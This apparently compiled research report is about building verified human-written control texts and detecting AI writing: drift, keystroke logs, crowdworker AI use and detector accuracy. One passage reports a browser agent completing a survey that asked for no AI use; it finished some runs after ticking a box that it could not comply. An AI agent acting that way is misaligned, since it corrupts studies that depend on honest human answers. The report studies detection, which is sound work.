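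Two versions of the same document give the closest match. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compares detector scores for academic papers before and after professional editing, which keeps the topic and author the same. It also analyses papers from 2018–2022 and 2023–2025 separately to check whether the effect of editing changed after ChatGPT's release.

Even when the topics match, a model may not write as people did at the time. For example, a 2026 model asked to describe a 2021 phone may use phrases that became popular later. The researcher can ask it to avoid later facts and expressions, but should check its output.

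A match with text from one year also says little about other years. Cao, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text*, studied 412 authors who had written for at least five consecutive years. For each of their 6,086 abstracts, blog posts and news articles, three models wrote texts in the same genre with the same keywords and length. The researchers then turned every text into a list of numbers, averaged the lists for each author and year, and measured the distance between one year's average and the next:

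drift from year *t* to year *t* + 1 = √(sum of the squared differences between the two averages)

If each text were described by only two numbers, an author who moved from (0.2, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.9) would have drifted by √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. The total drift is the sum of the yearly distances.

When the lists represented meaning, 75% to 85% of the human authors drifted more than their AI counterparts, depending on the model, but only 20% to 33% did when the lists represented word choice. The gap between AI and human text can therefore grow or shrink over time depending on what a study measures, even if both cover the same topics.

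These percentages need some caution. The academic part had 500 abstracts, one per year from each of 100 authors over five years, so an author's drift there is just the difference between successive papers. Some of the human texts are also from 2023 and 2024 and could contain AI writing. The news articles don't have that problem because they end in 2022.

### Placebo comparisons

A researcher can estimate how much drift matters by running the same analysis on two sets of human text from different years before AI. This is a placebo comparison, because AI can't have caused any difference between the sets. For a study that compares human text from 2021 with AI text from 2026, a suitable placebo compares human text from 2016 with human text from 2021, which has the same five-year gap.

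Suppose that 9% of the AI texts contain a certain word, compared with 5% of the human texts from 2021. Drift could explain most of the four-point difference if the share of human texts containing the word also rose from 2% to 5% between 2016 and 2021, but it is a less likely explanation if the share stayed at 5%. One pair of years may be unusual, so the researcher should repeat the test with others, such as 2014 and 2019. The 15.1% in Ren and colleagues' simulation is a placebo result, since the method detected AI writing where there was practically none.

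Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, ran placebo comparisons on 14.4 million biomedical abstracts. They looked for words that were more common in 2024 than earlier years would predict, then repeated the analysis for every year from 2013 to 2023.

From 2013 to 2019, no word exceeded its predicted share of abstracts by more than one percentage point. "Ebola" was about ten times as common as predicted in 2015, and "zika" about 40 times in 2017, but both were still rare. During Covid, pandemic words exceeded their predicted shares by up to 3.7 points. In 2024, the style word "potential" exceeded its predicted share by 4.5 points.

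Using only the quiet years as a placebo would understate drift. No word moved by more than a point in those years, but the Covid years show that drift can move a word almost as far as AI did. The main difference in 2024 was the kind of word. The excess words of the Covid years were nearly all content words, such as "respiratory", while those of 2024 were nearly all style words, two-thirds of them verbs. (The researchers sorted the words without seeing which year each came from.) A study of style can therefore remove much of the drift by leaving out words tied to topics.

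Control words can also serve as placebos. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (2024) compares a group of words that ChatGPT favours with control groups of similarly frequent words. In machine learning papers from a 2024 conference, the favoured group had risen 3.4 standard deviations more than the average control group in abstracts, and 5.8 more in the talks. General drift would also have affected the control groups, so it probably doesn't explain the whole rise.

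Studies that skip the placebo test are harder to interpret. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) estimates that AI influenced 15.3% of abstracts in that field in 2024 and 26.9% in 2025. It used the words that best separated later abstracts from a 2022 baseline, which favours words that became more common for any reason. Repeating the selection with 2020 and 2022 would show how large a gap the method produces without ChatGPT.

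Changes in formatting can also look like drift. When journals start adding a copyright line or a "How to cite this article" note, the words in that text appear to surge. Kobak and colleagues used more than 100 search patterns to remove such text from 270,189 abstracts.

### Subtracting a trend

If human writing was already moving in one direction before AI, several control years allow a researcher to estimate where it would be now. Suppose that a study measures how many product descriptions contain the word "seamless" and finds these invented shares:

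| Texts | Share containing "seamless" |
|---|---|
| Human, 2017 | 4% |
| Human, 2019 | 5% |
| Human, 2021 | 6% |
| AI, 2026 | 8% |

The AI uses the word in 8% of its descriptions, a third more than the 6% share in the human texts from 2021. But the human share was rising by half a percentage point a year. Five more years at that rate would bring it to 6% + 5 × 0.5% = 8.5%, so after allowing for the trend, the AI uses the word slightly less often than we would expect from people.

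This assumes that human use would have kept rising at the same rate until 2026 without AI. If the rise had slowed to half that rate after 2021, the human share would be 7.25% and the AI would still overuse the word. Checking the assumption directly would require the recent human texts that the researcher lacks. Even a correct projection describes a world without AI, but people today may have picked up phrases from AI text.

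However, the researcher can test this assumption on past data by fitting a trend to texts from 2012, 2014 and 2016, predicting the share in 2021, and comparing the prediction with the actual figure. If the prediction is off by three percentage points, a projection to 2026 deserves little trust.

Projections also magnify sampling error. With 2,000 human texts from each of the three years, extending a straight line through the shares to 2026 gives a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 points. The projected share could be anywhere from 6% to 11%, so researchers couldn't tell whether the AI overuses the word. With 20,000 texts a year, the margin shrinks to about 0.8 points, still too wide to distinguish 8% from 8.5%.

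Kobak and colleagues looked only two years ahead and had about a million abstracts a year. Their rule for a word's expected share in 2024 was

expected share = 2022 share + 2 × (2022 share − 2021 share)

If a word appeared in 2% of abstracts in 2021 and 2.5% in 2022, its expected share in 2024 would be 3.5%. If a word's share had fallen between 2021 and 2022, they kept the 2022 figure instead of projecting a further fall, so that they wouldn't count a word as a sign of AI just because it had stopped declining. They left 2023 out of the trend because ChatGPT could already have affected that year's abstracts.

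By grouping many style words, they estimated that AI had processed at least 10% of the abstracts from 2024. The published version, *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025), raised this to 13.5%, the figure that Nakajima and Mizuno cite. Both are minimum estimates because AI can process an abstract without adding any of the marker words. But if the use of these words was naturally rising faster than the assumed trend, both estimates are too high.

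### Archived text that models have memorised

Archived text would be a flawed control even if human writing had not changed since 2021. Language models have probably trained on much of the archived text, which may make it unusually easy for them to predict.

This affects detectors that work by likelihood. Such a detector has a language model read a text and notes the probability, *p*, that the model gave to each word before seeing it. A common summary of these probabilities is perplexity, which for a text of *n* words is

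perplexity = (1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*)

If the model gives every word a probability of 5%, the perplexity is 20. If it has memorised the passage and gives every word a probability of 90%, the perplexity is only 1.1. Models tend to write words to which they give a high probability, so these detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of AI writing.

*Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024), which introduces a detector of this type, tested it on 11 famous texts. The detector classed three of them as machine-written and gave the US Constitution the most machine-like score. Most archived text is much less famous, so the effect on an ordinary forum post from 2019 is probably small. The risk is greatest for text with many copies online, such as classic books, speeches, legal wording and widely reprinted news stories.

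Memorised text can make a detector's measured false positive rate higher than it would be on new human writing, while text in an outdated style can make the rate lower if that text resembles the detector's training examples. There is no reason to expect these two errors to cancel out.

Models can also reproduce archived text from memory. A model asked to continue the first half of a published paper may reproduce the real second half. Researchers would then be comparing the human text with a copy of itself, and would underestimate the difference between AI and human writing. They can check for this by searching each continuation for long runs of words that also occur in the original.

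Where a model's training data is public, searching it for the control texts doesn't fully rule out this problem. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports that models completed some passages word for word even after the researchers had filtered matching text out of the training data. One was the clause that makes the Constitution "the supreme Law of the Land". Others were page headings and tables whose wording is easy to guess from how they begin, so an exact match doesn't always prove that a model memorised the passage.

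The best check for memorisation is to test a model on text newer than the model. Desai and colleagues did this with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which judge a text by reading it instead of calculating its perplexity. On 200 stories published or generated after their training data ended, the models were at most 3.4 percentage points less accurate than on the older fiction, so memory probably explains little of their success. But the check included only 50 newly published human stories, and the researchers had no independent proof that people wrote them.

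### Changing every year to 2026

Archived text may also contain clues to when it was written. A model that has learned when ChatGPT appeared could label an essay human simply because it mentions "last summer, in 2018". It would do well on archived text but fail on new human writing, which has no such clue.

Desai and colleagues tested whether the years mentioned in a document affect models' verdicts on its authorship. They used 190 documents that mentioned a year, 76 of them fully human. They replaced every year with 2026, except in web addresses and arXiv identifiers, and asked four models to judge both versions. Each model gave one verdict on who wrote the prose and another on who had the ideas. Models sometimes give different answers to the same text, so the researchers also ran the original documents twice.

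| Model | Ideas: verdicts changed by new years | Ideas: changed by a rerun | Prose: verdicts changed by new years | Prose: changed by a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 30 | 11 | 22 | 15 |

For the three strongest models, changing the years made no more difference than running the test again. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did rely on dates. With the years changed, it switched 29 verdicts on ideas to "AI" and one to "human", and its accuracy on ideas fell from 84.7% to 69.5%.

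In 9.5% of Opus 5.5's explanations for fully human texts, a date was given as evidence that the text was older than language models. On prose in which a model had written or reworded a person's ideas, its accuracy was 35.4% when it gave this reason, compared with 80.3% for such texts overall. The dates may have caused the errors, but these texts may also have been lightly edited and hard to classify anyway. Changing the years had little effect, which makes the second explanation more likely.

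The test changed only the years, so an essay about the first Covid lockdown would still read like one from 2020. A model could infer the essay's age from its events, products and turns of phrase, and use that age as evidence that a human wrote it. Removing those clues would mean rewriting so much of the essay that it would no longer be the original human text.

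## Collecting new text from people under observation

A researcher who needs human writing without clues to an earlier year has to ask people to write it now. The evidence that AI played no part then has to come from observing the writing, through a supervisor in the room, an editor that keeps a writing record (a log of keystrokes, edits and AI requests), or both.

### The AITDNA sessions

Dycke and colleagues used both methods for AITDNA, the collection on which they tested their definitions of AI text. Ninety-nine people contributed, in eight sessions. The researchers recruited them at universities, through writing workshops and on the paid-study site Prolific, where they first ran a pilot round and kept only people who wrote good essays. A session lasted about 90 minutes and went like this:

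1. Participants joined in person or online. One of the researchers gave instructions and answered questions.
2. Each participant wrote a first text alone, in an editor with its AI functions switched off.
3. After a short warm-up with the AI functions on, they wrote three more texts with a language model, which could continue their text or revise a passage they selected.
4. They filled in a survey about the experience.

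The tasks were to argue a position, write something creative or explain a concept, and each text was supposed to be 350 to 450 words long. Two sessions were for postgraduates and covered scientific writing, including peer reviews.

The text without AI came first, which is useful for a control group because no phrase or idea from the session's language model could carry over into it.

The editor logged every insertion and deletion, as well as each request to the model and its reply. The researchers then discarded any text into which someone had pasted more than 60 characters (about ten words) from outside the editor. This removed 90 of the 452 texts (20%), leaving 362, of which 95 were written without AI.

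Dycke and colleagues admit that the rule is too selective, since it also removes a text whose author pasted in a long quotation. For a control group, losing some money by discarding an honestly written text is better than contaminating the set with an AI text.

The protocol's main weakness is that participants can retype chatbot text. If a participant reads a chatbot's answer on a phone and types it into the editor, the log contains no paste, and the researchers describe no other check that would catch it. A supervisor in the same room would probably notice the phone, but one on a video call might not. Anyone who copies the protocol to build a control group should hold all sessions in person and reveal the topics only after phones are put away.

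### Student essays, exams, handwriting and speech

Jelson, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *NIRVANA*, recorded 77 American college students as each wrote an essay on automation in an editor with ChatGPT built in. The log contains every keystroke, every paste and the full conversation with the chatbot. The students could use ChatGPT as much as they liked, so the collection as a whole can't serve as a human control group and is better suited to studying mixed authorship.

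The median student sent ChatGPT only two messages, and a researcher could keep just the essays by students who sent none. But those students chose not to use it, which may make them unusual. They also worked on their own computers, where they could have opened another chatbot.

Proctored exams give people a reason to write as well as they can, but also to cheat. *Keystroke Analysis in Digital Test Security* (Niu, Shih and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Duolingo English Test, an online exam, uses keystroke and mouse data to find candidates who are typing out text from another source. Proctors receive the results as leads. If proctors need this help, watching candidates online is probably not enough on its own. Exam essays are also an unusual genre, because candidates may have memorized set phrases.

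People writing by hand in a supervised room can't paste in text. But handwriting leaves no record of pauses and deletions, and someone has to type up the pages without correcting them. Kelly and colleagues could easily use pen and paper because their test needed only short answers. Typing up a thousand essays would be expensive.

People can't easily use a chatbot while speaking unscripted to a listener. However, transcripts are full of restarts and loose sentences, so they would make a poor control for AI essays and are better suited to studies of spoken conversation. Automatic transcription can tidy up the wording, so a person should check the transcript against the recording.

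### What a writing record can prove

A writing record shows which characters someone typed, pasted and deleted, and when. If 300 words arrive in a single paste, the researcher can drop the text without judging its style. But the record can't show whether the person copied the words from another source while typing, or whose ideas they express. People wrote the TwiceTold stories from a model's outlines, and a log of their sessions might have looked like ordinary composition.

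Researchers have tried to detect retyping from the way people type. In *Plagiarism Detection Using Keystroke Logs*, Crossley, Holmes and colleagues (2024) had online workers retype 500 good essays that other paid workers had composed before ChatGPT's release. The original writers deleted 115 words on average, while the copyists deleted 17. The original writers' pauses were also more than twice as long. A program trained on such features made only three errors on 300 test essays.

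The program's errors included essays labeled as composed whose writers had inserted or deleted almost nothing. Crossley and colleagues note that AI may have written these, because GPT-3 was already available. If so, the program correctly classified essays that had been mislabeled.

This test was easy because the copyists copied word for word and had no reason to hide it. In *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics*, Mehta, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had students type out ChatGPT's answers and had a second group reword them while typing. One of their programs reached an F1 score of 0.91 on the retyped answers but only 0.76 on the reworded ones, where it misclassified 16% of one class and 26% of the other. Another program scored higher on the reworded answers (0.87) but lower on the retyped ones (0.82).

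Suppose 50 of 1,000 writers reworded a chatbot's answer. With error rates of 16% and 26%, the first program would miss 8 to 13 of them and reject 150 to 250 honest writers, depending on which rate is for misses and which is for false alarms. Some false alarms are acceptable, because a researcher can drop a text without accusing anyone of cheating. But rejecting about a fifth of the honest writers because of how they type would change who is in the sample.

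These programs also transfer poorly to new collections. When Mehta and colleagues trained the first program on some collections and tested it on others, its F1 score ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. If half the texts are copied, labeling every text as copied scores 0.67, so the lowest score is no better than using no test. In one case, the program misclassified 95% of one class, giving nearly every text the same label.

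### Pauses before difficult words

A newer approach compares a writer's pauses with the text. People who are composing tend to pause before a difficult word or clause while they work out what to write, while copyists keep a steadier pace. Condrey (2026), in *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification*, measures this with a rank correlation between the difficulty of each word and the length of the pause before it. Zero means no relationship, and 1 means the longest pauses always come before the hardest words. Condrey, who works for the company Writerslogic, gives typical values of 0.35 to 0.55 for composing and below 0.15 for copying. The two ranges come from different datasets, so differences between the people or the tasks may explain some of the gap.

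Condrey tested a classifier on logs from 4,971 writers, using an approximation of this measure and six other timing features. It got an AUC of 0.83, which means it correctly ranks a random honest session against a random dishonest one 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is useful for choosing which sessions to look at, but much too weak for certifying a text.

The paper also lists people whose typing the method may misclassify. Second-language writers often pause to find a word even when they are copying, and slow typists have similar pauses, so their copied text could look composed. Dictation leaves no keystrokes, and the method would need separate testing for languages such as Japanese, which people type through conversion software.

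Pasting is far easier to recognise. Davalos and Zhang (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, analysed 1,447 logged sessions from CoAuthor, an older collection in which people wrote with suggestions from GPT-3. They added 400 simulated sessions in which a writer pastes nearly the whole text and then edits it lightly. Their classifier found almost all the simulated sessions and mistook only one real session for pasting.

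However, it often confused sessions that had little or no AI text with sessions that had more, scoring an F1 of only 0.61 on the former. A control group under a strict rule needs that distinction. Davalos and Zhang also say that a person who retypes AI text at a natural pace would escape any check based on timing alone. The record therefore works best as a supplement to supervision, which makes retyping difficult.

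### Paid writers working unsupervised

Paying people to write at home is much easier, but the researcher then has to trust them. In 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, had used a language model for a summarising task.

That figure is now mainly of historical interest. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, measured AI use in July and August 2025 through a survey about drones with several open-ended questions. They suspected a participant of using AI if the person copied text from the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted an answer to every open-ended question, or admitted using AI.

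| Platform | Version of the survey | Participants | Suspected AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 5 minutes | 50 | 8% |
| Prolific | 10 minutes | 50 | 2% |
| Prolific | 5 minutes, with a request not to use AI | 50 | 0% |
| Mechanical Turk | 5 minutes | 49 | 83.7% |
| Mechanical Turk | 5 minutes, with pasting blocked | 51 | At least 27.5% |

The difference between the two platforms is far too large to be due to chance. Mechanical Turk had other problems too. In the basic version, 41% of its participants had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together.

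The three Prolific results differ by only a few people. Zero out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, so the experiment can't show whether the request worked. Everyone on Prolific denied using AI, including the five people whose pasting looked suspicious.

Real AI use on Prolific may be higher than 8%. The method misses people who retype an answer and those who photograph the survey for a chatbot and paste only some of the replies. The typical answer from participants not under suspicion was only 12 words long, and people have more reason to seek help with a 400-word essay. In an earlier study, 34% of Prolific participants reported using language models for open-ended questions, though some may have been thinking of past surveys. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, some participants used AI despite an explicit ban.

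Blocking paste seems to reduce AI use, but Xu and Malkin advise against it. With pasting blocked, 29% of the Mechanical Turk participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that called for an explanation. Also, 14% of the responses arrived without keystroke data, perhaps because those participants had disabled the logging. Another reason to allow pasting in essays is that a log immediately shows a pasted chatbot answer, while someone who can't paste may retype it.

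For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free text from paid online workers, 44 had noticed AI use. The figure was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that others had missed it and that the true share of affected studies could be higher.

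Thirty-one of the 44 had taken precautions. About two-thirds of the 31 had warned participants, 61% had used attention checks, a third had blocked copying and pasting, and a fifth had added CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep out bots. All 31 still found AI text, but the survey asked about precautions only if people had noticed AI use, so this doesn't prove that the precautions were useless.

Some of the usual warning signs of AI use are doubtful. For example, 64% of the 44 researchers took unusually fast work as a sign of AI, but the suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's study were slower. Their median time was ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, though that difference could be chance. More than half of the 44 researchers excluded suspicious answers, but 14% kept them without any special treatment. A published collection of text from paid workers may therefore contain AI answers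 that its makers knew about.

AI agents that control a web browser can also complete a survey without the participant. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin ran three such agents on the version that asked people not to use AI. Google's and Anthropic's agents refused in every run. Perplexity's finished 7 of 30 runs, each time ticking a box indicating that it could not promise to avoid AI. Newer agents may behave differently, but the request takes little effort to add and is worth including. A question at the end about AI use is also worth including, with a promise that the answer won't affect payment.

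### What 1,000 texts would cost

Ren and colleagues expect verified recent human text to be expensive, because someone has to pay the writers and make sure they don't use AI. We can roughly estimate the cost for essays of about 400 words.

The table below assumes that writers earn $15 an hour, the rate in Xu and Malkin's study, and that the recruitment fee is 30% of their pay. It also assumes that staff cost $30 an hour and that one supervisor spends an hour and a half on each group of 12 writers. The shares of usable texts are guesses.

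| Cost per essay | Unsupervised, 45 minutes | Supervised, 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $11.25 | $15.00 |
| Recruitment fee | $3.38 | $4.50 |
| Supervisor | – | $3.75 |
| Three minutes to check the text and its log | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| Total | $16.13 | $24.75 |
| Share of texts usable | 90% | 95% |
| **Cost of 1,000 usable texts** | **$17,900** | **$26,100** |

These figures leave out the software, the room and the time needed for ethics approval. The pay is realistic, since Crossley and colleagues paid $12 for 40 to 50 minutes of work that included one essay. *NIRVANA* offered a one-in-five chance of a $10 gift card, an average of $2 per student, but few researchers could expect to collect 1,000 essays that way.

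Supervision adds about $8 to the cost of each usable text. This is worth paying when calibrating a detector, because even 2% contamination can ruin the threshold. The unsupervised texts would probably be good enough for a study of average sentence length.

The platform matters more than the supervisor. If 84% of the texts were unusable, as the Mechanical Turk result suggests, 1,000 usable ones would cost about $99,000, and the researcher would have little reason to trust even those. Copying the AITDNA sessions exactly would also be expensive, because each person writes only one text without AI in a 90-minute session. If the supervisor spends two hours on each group and the other assumptions stay the same, 1,000 usable texts would cost about $37,600. The other three texts from each person are worth paying for only if the study also needs mixed human and AI writing.

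### Who agrees, and what they write

People who agree to write without AI may not write like those who refuse. In programming, many of METR's participants held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Of the 1,447 CoAuthor writing sessions, only 56 contained no AI text. In the 194 sessions with little or no AI text, the writers typed faster and paused about half as often as those in the other sessions. They may have been more fluent writers who saw no need for help, but the others also had to stop and read the suggestions, which would have slowed them down.

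The size of the error depends on how many people refuse and how different they are:

error = share who refuse × (average for those who agree − average for those who refuse)

Suppose 30% of the people invited refuse. Those who agree use "crucial" 10 times per 100,000 words, and those who refuse would have used it 16 times. The rate for everyone invited would be 11.8, so the control group's rate of 10 is too low by 0.3 × (16 − 10) = 1.8. A chatbot that uses the word 30 times per 100,000 words would seem to use it 3 times as often as people do, but the correct ratio is about 2.5.

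The 16 didn't write anything, so nobody can measure them directly. But a researcher can limit the problem by mentioning the ban on AI only after people arrive, when fewer are likely to leave. The consent form must then say clearly that they can leave without losing their pay. Reporting how many people refused also helps, as does asking those who refused for something they wrote before ChatGPT.

When the same people write with and without AI, as in AITDNA, differences between people don't affect that comparison, but the participants may still not be typical of writers in general. Some of AITDNA's participants came from universities, and those from Prolific had passed a writing test. Of the 77 students in *NIRVANA*, 62 were under 25.

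Dycke and colleagues acknowledge that laboratory conditions also affect how people write, and their time limit is one possible cause. The instructions allowed ten minutes per text, so a participant who reached 400 words had to write 40 words a minute. The students in *NIRVANA* averaged about 17 words a minute, some of them with ChatGPT's help, and the better essays in Crossley and colleagues' collection ran to about 365 words with a limit of 30 minutes. A text written in ten minutes is a first draft, so if a researcher compares it with a chatbot's polished essay, some of the difference will come from haste.

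More time and a second session for revision would help, but participants would still be writing on someone else's topic for a reader who doesn't need the text. A supervised session can produce a plausible product description or complaint letter, but not a report that somebody worked on for three weeks. For long documents, the best substitute may be to record the writing process on the author's own computer throughout the project, although nobody would be there to see whether the author was copying text from a phone.

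### Whether unaided writers are still independent of AI

People who write under observation, with no access to a chatbot, may still have spent the past three years reading chatbot answers, which could influence how they write. Xu and Malkin cite research by Yakura and colleagues showing that people have become more likely to use words that language models favour, such as "delve". *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* reports that words ChatGPT favours had become more common in conference talks as well as in abstracts. The speakers may have been reading from scripts that a model had helped to write, so the talks don't prove that people had absorbed the words.

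Supervised essays would be a cleaner test. Crossley and colleagues' collection contains nearly 5,000 essays that people wrote before ChatGPT's release, on four questions from an old college entrance exam. A researcher could give similar people today the same questions and the same 30 minutes in a supervised room. Any increase in the use of "delve" could not then come from writers copying a chatbot during the session. Some of the increase might still reflect ordinary language change, so the study would also need control words that models don't overuse.

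People can pick up ideas from chatbots as well as words. One AITDNA task asks people to explain a concept that they recently learned and found exciting. In 2026, some of them may have learned it from a chatbot, and their explanation could follow the chatbot's order and examples even though they typed every word unaided.

One response is that people now write this way. People have always picked up words from newspapers, teachers and television, and a word learned from a chatbot belongs to the writer as much as one learned from a novel. On this view, the essays are human-written and the researcher should leave them as they are. Removing the ones with AI-favoured words would leave only people who write in an older style.

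That argument is right for studies of current practice, such as whether readers today can distinguish a chatbot from a person. It works less well for studies of how far a model's style departs from the way people wrote before they had read any AI text. Suppose a chatbot uses a word 12 times per 100,000 words, while people used it twice in 2021 and now use it 4 times in supervised essays. The chatbot uses the word six times as often as people did in 2021 and three times as often as they do now. Both figures are correct, so researchers should state which comparison they are reporting.

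If the two styles keep converging, the second figure will keep shrinking even if the chatbot never changes. New essays can't show how people would write today if they had never read a chatbot's answers. Old essays can't either, because human writing would have changed since 2021 anyway.

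## Screening recent text with a detector

Supervised writing is expensive and a little artificial, while recent essays, reviews and product pages are plentiful. Many researchers will therefore prefer to collect these and use a detector to remove the AI-written ones. The best detectors catch nearly all AI-written text when it is ordinary English prose from models the detector's makers have studied. They do much worse on text from brand-new models, on text rewritten to pass as human, and in a few genres. Researchers can't tell from the texts that remain which of these problems is present.

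### Three kinds of detector

Likelihood methods rely on perplexity, which is low when a language model finds a text easy to predict. Perplexity alone is a poor guide, though, because it also depends on the subject. If someone asks a chatbot for a story about a capybara that studies astrophysics, the story will look improbable to any model that hasn't seen the request, even though a model wrote it. Binoculars, the detector that gave the US Constitution such a machine-like score, corrects for this with a ratio:

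score = log(perplexity) / log(cross-perplexity)

Cross-perplexity is high when the model gives a low probability to the words that a second, similar model would predict at each point. An unusual subject raises both perplexity and cross-perplexity, so it has less effect on their ratio.

Suppose two texts both have a perplexity of 20, but the cross-perplexity is 50 for the capybara story and 15 for the other text. The story's score is log 20 / log 50 = 0.77. Its words are odd, but less odd than a model's own choices would typically be at those points, which suggests that a model wrote it. The other text's score is log 20 / log 15 = 1.11, which suggests that a person wrote it. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) classified texts with scores below 0.85 as AI-written.

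Binoculars needs no training examples, but it is no longer among the best detectors. The same study compared seven detectors on text from eight families of models. Pangram averaged 98% accuracy, GPTZero 91%, and Originality.ai and the free detector ImBD 90% each. The other free detectors, including Binoculars, scored lower.

Pangram is a trained classifier, a neural network that learns from labelled examples of human and AI text. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, call the training method "hard negative mining with synthetic mirrors". It works roughly like this:

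1. The developers collect human texts, mostly from before 2022.
2. For each text, they have a language model write a "mirror", an AI text on the same subject.
3. They train the network to distinguish the human texts from the mirrors.
4. They run it on many more human texts, find the ones it wrongly flags, add these and their mirrors to the training set, and train it again.

Each mirror covers the same subject as a human text, so the network can't identify AI text by its subject. Emi and Spero credit the method with a much lower false positive rate in genres where human text is plentiful, such as reviews. But the network's only examples of AI text come from the models that wrote the mirrors, and a later model may write differently.

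The simplest method is to give a text to a general-purpose model and ask whether a human or an AI wrote it. Desai and colleagues used a single prompt, with no examples and no web access. They asked the model to list the main clues, with quotations, and then estimate the share of the text that AI had written. They counted a text as AI-written if the estimate was at least 0.5.

Earlier studies correctly found language models unreliable at judging who wrote a text, but newer models are more accurate. On a sample of 860 documents, OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024 was right 55% of the time, GPT-5.2 from 2025 was right 75% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, was right 94% of the time. Some models also cost less than a commercial detector. Desai and colleagues paid about $27 per 1,000 documents for GPT-6.1 Sol, compared with $376 at Pangram 4.1's standard price.

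A general model also outputs reasons along with its verdict, so in doubtful cases a researcher can look up the passages it quotes. These reasons aren't proof, though. Different models mostly cited the same evidence but agreed less about which piece was decisive.

### The theoretical limit

No detector can separate two kinds of text that are the same. Ren and colleagues state this as a limit on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of AI texts that a detector flags and the share of human texts that it passes:

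balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + 1 − false positive rate) / 2

Guessing gives 50%. The limit is

balanced accuracy ≤ (1 + TV) / 2

where TV is the total variation distance between human and AI text. To find it, take any set of possible texts and compare the probability that a human text belongs to the set with the probability that an AI text does. TV is the largest difference that any set can give. It is 0 if people and models produce every text equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

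The texts that a detector flags are one such set. The probability that an AI text is in this set is the detector's sensitivity, and the probability that a human text is in it is the false positive rate. The difference between the two rates therefore can't exceed TV, and substituting TV for this difference in the formula for balanced accuracy gives the limit.

Suppose that product descriptions come in only three versions. People write the plain one 50% of the time, the ordinary one 30% and the flowery one 20%, while a chatbot writes them 20%, 30% and 50% of the time. A detector can do no better than to flag the flowery version, which catches 50% of the AI texts but wrongly flags 20% of the human ones. The total variation distance (TV) between the human and AI texts is 0.3, so balanced accuracy can't exceed 65%. If the detector must never flag a human text, it can't flag anything, because people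 write all three versions.

Real texts are much longer and more varied, so human and AI writing overlap far less. Ren and colleagues found that Pangram had a balanced accuracy of 98% on ordinary AI abstracts. By the same formula, TV for those abstracts must have been at least about 0.96. With suitable training data, their own small detectors could separate human and AI text almost perfectly, even when given only single sentences.

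For now, the limit does not explain why detectors fail on fully AI-written text. It may matter more for light edits, since a human essay with eight changed words is still very close to an untouched one. It would also matter if models and people came to write more alike, because TV would shrink and even a perfectly trained detector would become less accurate.

### Accuracy on plainly generated text

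An influential earlier benchmark, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), tested Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and a free detector based on the language model RoBERTa on 1,992 passages in six genres, from news and novels to résumés. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, wrote the AI versions. On medium and long passages, Pangram almost never misclassified human or AI passages, and The Decoder reports that it missed no more than 2% of the texts from any of the four models. The RoBERTa detector wrongly labeled 30% to 69% of the human texts as AI-written.

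All four of those models are now old, but newer tests of plainly generated text give similar results. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 abstracts, encyclopaedia pages, Reddit posts and news articles written by three recent models, and both detectors caught every one. With only 200 texts, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

*Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives a still better miss rate of 0.34%, though this is the company's own figure. According to The Decoder, Pangram 4 is six times larger than its predecessor and has one-sixth as many misses.

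Desai and colleagues found a higher miss rate on their 24 public datasets, which range from peer reviews to fiction. Pangram 4.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts, with almost no false positives. Their 3% miss rate is about nine times the 0.34% that Pangram's developers report, probably because the datasets differ. This study also has ties to Pangram. Bradley Emi, one of the 12 authors, works there, Jenna Russell, another author, also co-wrote the Pangram 4 report, and the company gave the team free credits. But Gemini did as well as Pangram, which makes bias in the company's favour less of a worry.

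Another weakness of public datasets is that developers can train on them. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) warns against trusting any external benchmark as a current measure once it is public. Private test texts avoid this problem. Desai and colleagues cite a September 2026 evaluation by the company Vals AI, which used private writing samples and found Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra competitive with commercial detectors.

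How someone prompts a model affects detection more than which of the leading detectors a researcher chooses. Epoch AI, a research group, had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write passages of about 500 words. Half answered a basic request, such as one for a short story about a lost dog, and half imitated a particular author's style. The group then ran the passages through the detector versions available in June 2026.

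| AI text | Missed by Pangram | Missed by GPTZero | Missed by Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic request (297 passages) | 0% | 1% | Under 1% |
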